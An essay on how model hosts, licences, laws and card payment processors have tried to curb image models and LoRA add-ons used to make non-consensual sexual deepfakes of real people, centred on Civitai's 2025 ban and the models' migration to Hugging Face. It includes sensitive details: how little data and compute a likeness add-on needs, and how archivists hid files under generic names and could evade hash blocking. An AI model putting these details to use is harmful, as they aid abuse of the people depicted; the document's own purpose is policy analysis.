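The man who altered his colleague's photograph did not need an app store. Model hosts such as Hugging Face and Civitai offer image models that people can download and run on their own computers. After the download, the host has no further contact with the user, and no API provider sees the user's requests.

A model host holds the uploaded file and knows which account uploaded it. It also has the download count and the title, description, tags and sample pictures that the uploader normally adds. Once someone downloads the model, the host can no longer see what happens to that copy, and deleting the file only prevents further downloads from the host's own site.

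Some hosts also run models for their users, which makes them API providers for that part of their business. Civitai, for example, sells an on-site currency called Buzz, which users spend on generating images. It also lets users train small add-ons for image models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites the company's own figure of 446,000 add-ons trained there in 2024. Users have to supply the training pictures, so Civitai could check them before training the add-on.

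### What a listing reveals

A general image model such as Stable Diffusion can draw a wedding cake or a nude, and its listing doesn't show how a particular user will use it. An add-on has a narrower range of likely uses because someone has trained it to draw one thing well.

The usual kind of add-on is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Training a LoRA leaves the general model's numbers unchanged and produces a small correction to them. If one layer of the model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a full replacement would contain a million numbers. A LoRA might instead store 16,000 numbers in two smaller grids, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, and multiply them to get the correction. A LoRA takes little compute to train and is easy to share.

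Most of this is harmless tinkering. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) lists popular Civitai add-ons. The most downloaded, with 480,344 downloads, adjusts how detailed a picture looks, but several others produce sexual poses. Other add-ons depict one real person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, report that making such an add-on can take as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a computer with 24 GB of graphics memory.

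The title of such an add-on is usually the person's name, so the host knows who will appear in the pictures. It is harder to tell whether the pictures will be sexual. Of the Civitai models tagged "Celebrity", uploaders had tagged 14.5% as "sexy" but only 0.2% as "nude". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many uploaders did not disclose their models' purpose so as to stay within the site's rules, which covered the sample pictures on display rather than what the model could make. They suggest that hosts require evidence of the depicted person's consent. A host could apply that test without guessing anyone's intentions, but the test would also block a model made to mock a head of state.

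### How three hosts made their rules

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, describe three ways to judge a model: by what its uploader intended, by what people have done with it, or by what it could do. They compare these tests to intent, knowledge and strict liability in law. A host can often infer intent from the listing, but for the other two tests it must investigate or predict events elsewhere. In their early years, three hosts moved between these tests without much of a plan.

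Hugging Face had no suitable policy in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on over 130 million posts from a message board known for hateful content. He had already used the model to post more than 30,000 messages there. The company's chief executive first proposed keeping the model file available but disabling the online demo. Staff then blocked all access to the model because they had found no licence or access control that would limit it to research.

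In 2023 Hugging Face adopted a long list of restricted content, including anything published without the consent of the people represented. Two years later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that the company's policy banned sexual content made without consent but did not explicitly ban models of real people.

GitHub, a site for sharing software, treated two deepfake tools differently. In 2018 it apparently made people log in before downloading a face-swap program, then dropped that requirement the next year. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, a program that undressed women in photographs. The distinction made sense because the face-swap program had plenty of lawful uses and DeepNude had hardly any. But enforcement was weak, and Gorwa and Veale still found copies of DeepNude on the site in late 2023.

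Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation and terms of service that its staff said they had copied from a standard hosting agreement. In 2023 it banned suggestive pictures of real people and promised that a person would review new images made with any model whose uploader chose to mark it as depicting someone real.

That November, Civitai also introduced bounties that let users pay others to make a model of a particular person. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) notes that comparable sites have no such system. A bounty gives the host better warning than a listing does, because the request names the target before anyone has made the model. Civitai could refuse the request before there is a model to copy.

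### Licences that nobody enforces

Many developers attach a licence that forbids harmful uses. OpenRAIL, a popular family of these licences, prohibits, for example, making realistic pictures of people without disclosing that they are synthetic. Its share of Hugging Face's model pages rose from 0.54% in September 2022 to 9.81% by the end of January 2023, according to figures that Gorwa and Veale cite.

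Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had gone to court over such terms, and they doubt that many could win. A licence gives permission to use something the licensor owns, usually through copyright, but copyright probably doesn't cover a model's parameters. The terms might still work as a contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it wouldn't bind someone who simply got the file from a friend.

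Developers have little power to recall a model after releasing it under an open-source licence. Microsoft released a language model called WizardLM 2 under an ordinary open-source licence, then deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then people had downloaded and reshared it, and Microsoft could not withdraw the licence, as Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*. They propose licences that let a developer add restrictions or revoke permission later, after giving users time to adjust. Someone making fake nudes at home would probably never read a notice of such a change, though a company that audits its software might comply with it.

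Licences can still influence hosts, since Hugging Face promises to remove models that break their licence terms. But a host that enforces whatever terms developers write can end up removing satire. In the clearest example in Gorwa and Veale's study, Hugging Face removed a model in 2023 that apparently made China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing, relying on a component's licence that banned religious and political activities. Licences also don't help a host act on harms they don't mention. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of intimate images in the licence for Wan, the Chinese video model that dominates this field.

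### What the law asks of hosts

European platform law places few clear duties on model hosts. GitHub reported only 11 to 12 million monthly users in the EU in 2023, about a quarter of the number at which the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties begin. Gorwa and Veale found no clear place for hosts in the AI Act either. Smaller hosts must still act when they learn of illegal content, but this duty does not settle whether a model itself counts as illegal content because it can produce an illegal image. British law on child abuse images comes closest to treating such a model as illegal. It covers data "capable of conversion" into such an image, and Gorwa and Veale think some generative models would qualify.

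Arkansas passed a law in April 2025 that lets its attorney general sue a "provider or developer" of image generation technology that someone used to make a deepfake, if the firm lacked reasonable safeguards. The law clearly covers the company that trained the model, but a court would have to decide whether a site that only stores the model file is a provider.

In Australia, an industry standard from the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, explicitly covers "model distribution platforms". It took effect in December 2024. In November 2025 the regulator announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms for all account holders. The new terms require uploaders to take steps to prevent the use of their models for child sexual abuse or pro-terrorist material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach of these terms and fails to act, it risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

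This duty makes the licence problem less serious, because a regulator can penalise the host even if no developer ever sues a user. But it applies mainly once the host learns of a breach, and a host learns little about what happens on other people's computers. The standard also targets the worst material, such as child abuse, terrorism and extreme violence, so an add-on for making nudes of an adult colleague would largely fall outside it.

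### Counting models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024, which together had almost 15 million downloads. They also labelled 2,083 models of identifiable people on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand and found that 96% depicted women. A person did not have to be famous to appear in the "Celebrity" category, which included a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

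A few people uploaded a large share of the models. One account had uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one each. Money does not seem to have been the main motive, because the models had earned their makers about $1,500 in tips in total.

A later count looks much lower. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosts up to May 2026 for image models advertised for a harmful purpose. They found 23,947, but only 935 offered the likeness of a real person. Some of the difference is because Civitai had banned such models by then. Some is because the search relied on 99 keywords, such as "nudify", and would have missed a model labelled only with an actress's name.

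Their total, by contrast, may overstate harm. It counts copies separately and treats anything that at least one of seven hosts restricts as harmful, so it includes lawful pornography and thousands of models of copyrighted characters.

### The banks behind spam

Payment firms have disrupted an online trade before. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced spam for medicines, fake luxury goods and software from the emailed link to the sale. They bought products from the advertised sites and recorded which bank received the money. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Sellers could replace a blocked web address quickly and cheaply, but finding another bank willing to take card payments for such goods was slow and expensive.

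In a follow-up paper, *Priceless* (2012), Damon McCoy and colleagues studied brand owners who had begun to use this weakness. The owners made test purchases, identified the seller's bank and complained to the card networks, which pressed the bank to close the seller's account. This worked best when brand owners kept complaining, and some sellers of pirated software dropped the brands concerned or shut down. Others found new banks and began screening their customers to keep investigators out.

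Those sellers needed a card payment for every order, but someone who shares an add-on for free doesn't need a bank. Pressure through payment firms should therefore work much better on a commercial host, which needs income to cover its expenses, than on the volunteers who share add-ons there.

### How card processors changed Civitai

Civitai fits that prediction. In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, certain fetishes and hypnosis, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

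This did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. The company's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users to buy Buzz or an annual membership before card payments stopped, and promised that cryptocurrency and bank transfers would follow within a week. The processor ended service a day early, without warning.

On May 22 Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so pressure from the payment processors, who set the deadline, may not have been the only cause. Researchers later found that the site had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people.

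Civitai stayed in business, and a year later it still hosted more of the models counted by Wang and colleagues than any other host did. Payment firms had made it drop one kind of content within weeks, though journalists had reported on the same content for years with less effect.

### Where the banned models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Users had already begun organising on the chat service Discord to save the models, and some shared software for moving them to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the files there names like "LORA" or "Test model", so that neither visitors nor moderators could tell whom they depicted. A separate website listed the real names and sample pictures with links to the copies, which left Hugging Face without most of the information a host normally sees.

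Wang and colleagues found the same arrangement on a larger scale. CivArchive, a site with no published content policy, indexes models from many hosts and relies on Hugging Face to store files. Its collection grew suddenly on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. 80% of the Hugging Face folders that held these files had an empty description or none.

| What researchers or journalists counted | Number | What the number leaves out |
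|---|---|---|
| Models of real people that Civitai deleted | At least 50,000 | Copies people had already downloaded |
| Deleted models that 404 Media traced to Hugging Face | Over 5,000 | Copies on other sites |
| Harmful models on CivArchive that their original host had banned | 997 of 8,318 | Models that do not advertise a harmful purpose |

About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on a single host. The rest may have gone elsewhere or stayed on private computers, so this figure is only a minimum estimate of displacement.

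Hosts also routinely copy models from each other. Tensor.Art had a tool for importing models from Civitai, and the Chinese host LiblibAI labels many of its models as mirrored. A national regulator may have little power over a foreign host, but card networks operate almost everywhere. 404 Media (2025) reported that in July 2025 Tensor.Art banned sexual content and models of celebrities and suspended its import tool, citing the demands of credit card organisations.

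Hosts cannot control models that people have already downloaded, and the general models are already on private computers. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular open video models and found that Wan, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 62% of the search results for sexual models on Civitai and an archive site. It also accounted for 41% of the other results, so its general popularity explains much of its lead. Alibaba reports that it filtered the training data for inappropriate content, but it gives no details and did not answer the researchers' questions. If every American and European host removed Wan, people could keep using their copies or get new ones from China.

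Companies can still see some of the displaced use. Wang and colleagues found that one API provider, Runware, offered 3,928 of the models they had classed as harmful, and Runware can inspect the requests it receives. People without a powerful computer may rent one from a cloud provider, which could at least identify them through customer checks.

### What a duty on hosts could still reduce

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards can still help once a dangerous model is available, because many of the people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill, and small obstacles may stop them. Their paper cites research on piracy, which found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is helpful but probably overstates the effect of safeguards, because someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate, unlike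 a film pirate, has no lawful substitute and might search for longer.

The history of Stable Diffusion also suggests that convenience matters. Stability AI filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2. Users could have trained it back in, but few did. Civitai had 186 sexual models based on version 2, compared with 37,075 based on version 1 and 19,015 based on SDXL, a later version. But users who disliked the filtered version chose the others, so these figures cannot show that anyone made fewer sexual pictures.

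A duty on hosts would most help people whose likeness strangers want to share, such as actresses and women with a following online. Hosts could require proof of consent for any add-on that depicts a real person, refuse bounties for such add-ons and ban accounts that repeatedly upload them. They could also block known files by hash matching, as Ofcom recommends for images. The volunteers' website used hashes from Civitai to find identical copies on Hugging Face, which could have used the same hashes to reject them.

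Changing even one number in a file gives it a new hash, so determined archivists would soon adapt. But they would have to keep doing so, and there are few of them. Only 424 accounts uploaded the Hugging Face files that Wang and colleagues traced from CivArchive. Kamachee and colleagues note that some models of real people stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

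Models made for child abuse images are another good target for a prevention duty, since they have no lawful use. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload such models, and Hawkins and colleagues found none there that were designed to produce photorealistic children. They took this as evidence that a host can keep material out if it tries. However, Wang and colleagues put 1,105 models across the eight hosts in a category for minors in sexual contexts, though that category does not separate realistic pictures from drawings.

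The colleague would benefit least, because nobody has published an add-on of her and the man could train one at home with photographs from her social media accounts. He may not need one, because general models can redraw part of a single photograph. A host could stop him only if he used its tools to train the add-on or generate the picture.

### Card networks as censors

Civitai's experience also supports the main objection to using payment firms, that they can suppress lawful material without answering to anyone. The payment firms' demands reached well beyond fake nudes. Civitai dropped fictional hypnosis scenes and fully clothed pictures of politicians, and Tensor.Art banned all sexual content. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that Fansly, a site for selling images and videos, effectively banned furries, a subculture devoted to animal characters with human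 traits. Fansly blamed payment processors for treating some of this content as simulated bestiality. A government that banned all this would have to defend itself in court, but a card processor can simply withdraw its service, even a day early.

Payment firms can be defended as private businesses that may choose their customers, but this defence is less convincing because a merchant that loses card payments cannot easily replace them. The firms also closed an obvious gap that Civitai's own rules had left for years and nobody else had closed. That is a fair defence of the ban on models of real people, but not of the ban on hypnosis.

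Some of the excess arises because a card processor can't tell whether someone who buys Buzz will spend it on a landscape or a nude, so it asks for rules that cover the whole site. A heavy legal penalty would make this worse, just as the risk of penalties leads banks to close the accounts of money-transfer businesses.

A narrower law could improve on the present arrangement, which lets processors demand whatever they like. In the campaign against spam, brand owners had to buy a product and trace the payment before they complained. A victim or regulator could similarly show that a particular seller takes money for sexual models of real people. Wang and colleagues found sellers who could be investigated this way, including one operation that linked 668 models to a price list and had completed 914 commissions. California's AB 621 already gives payment firms 30 days to act on evidence about a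 deepfake pornography service. A legislature could also give the merchant a right to see and contest the complaint, and could protect a processor that keeps serving the merchant until an independent party decides.
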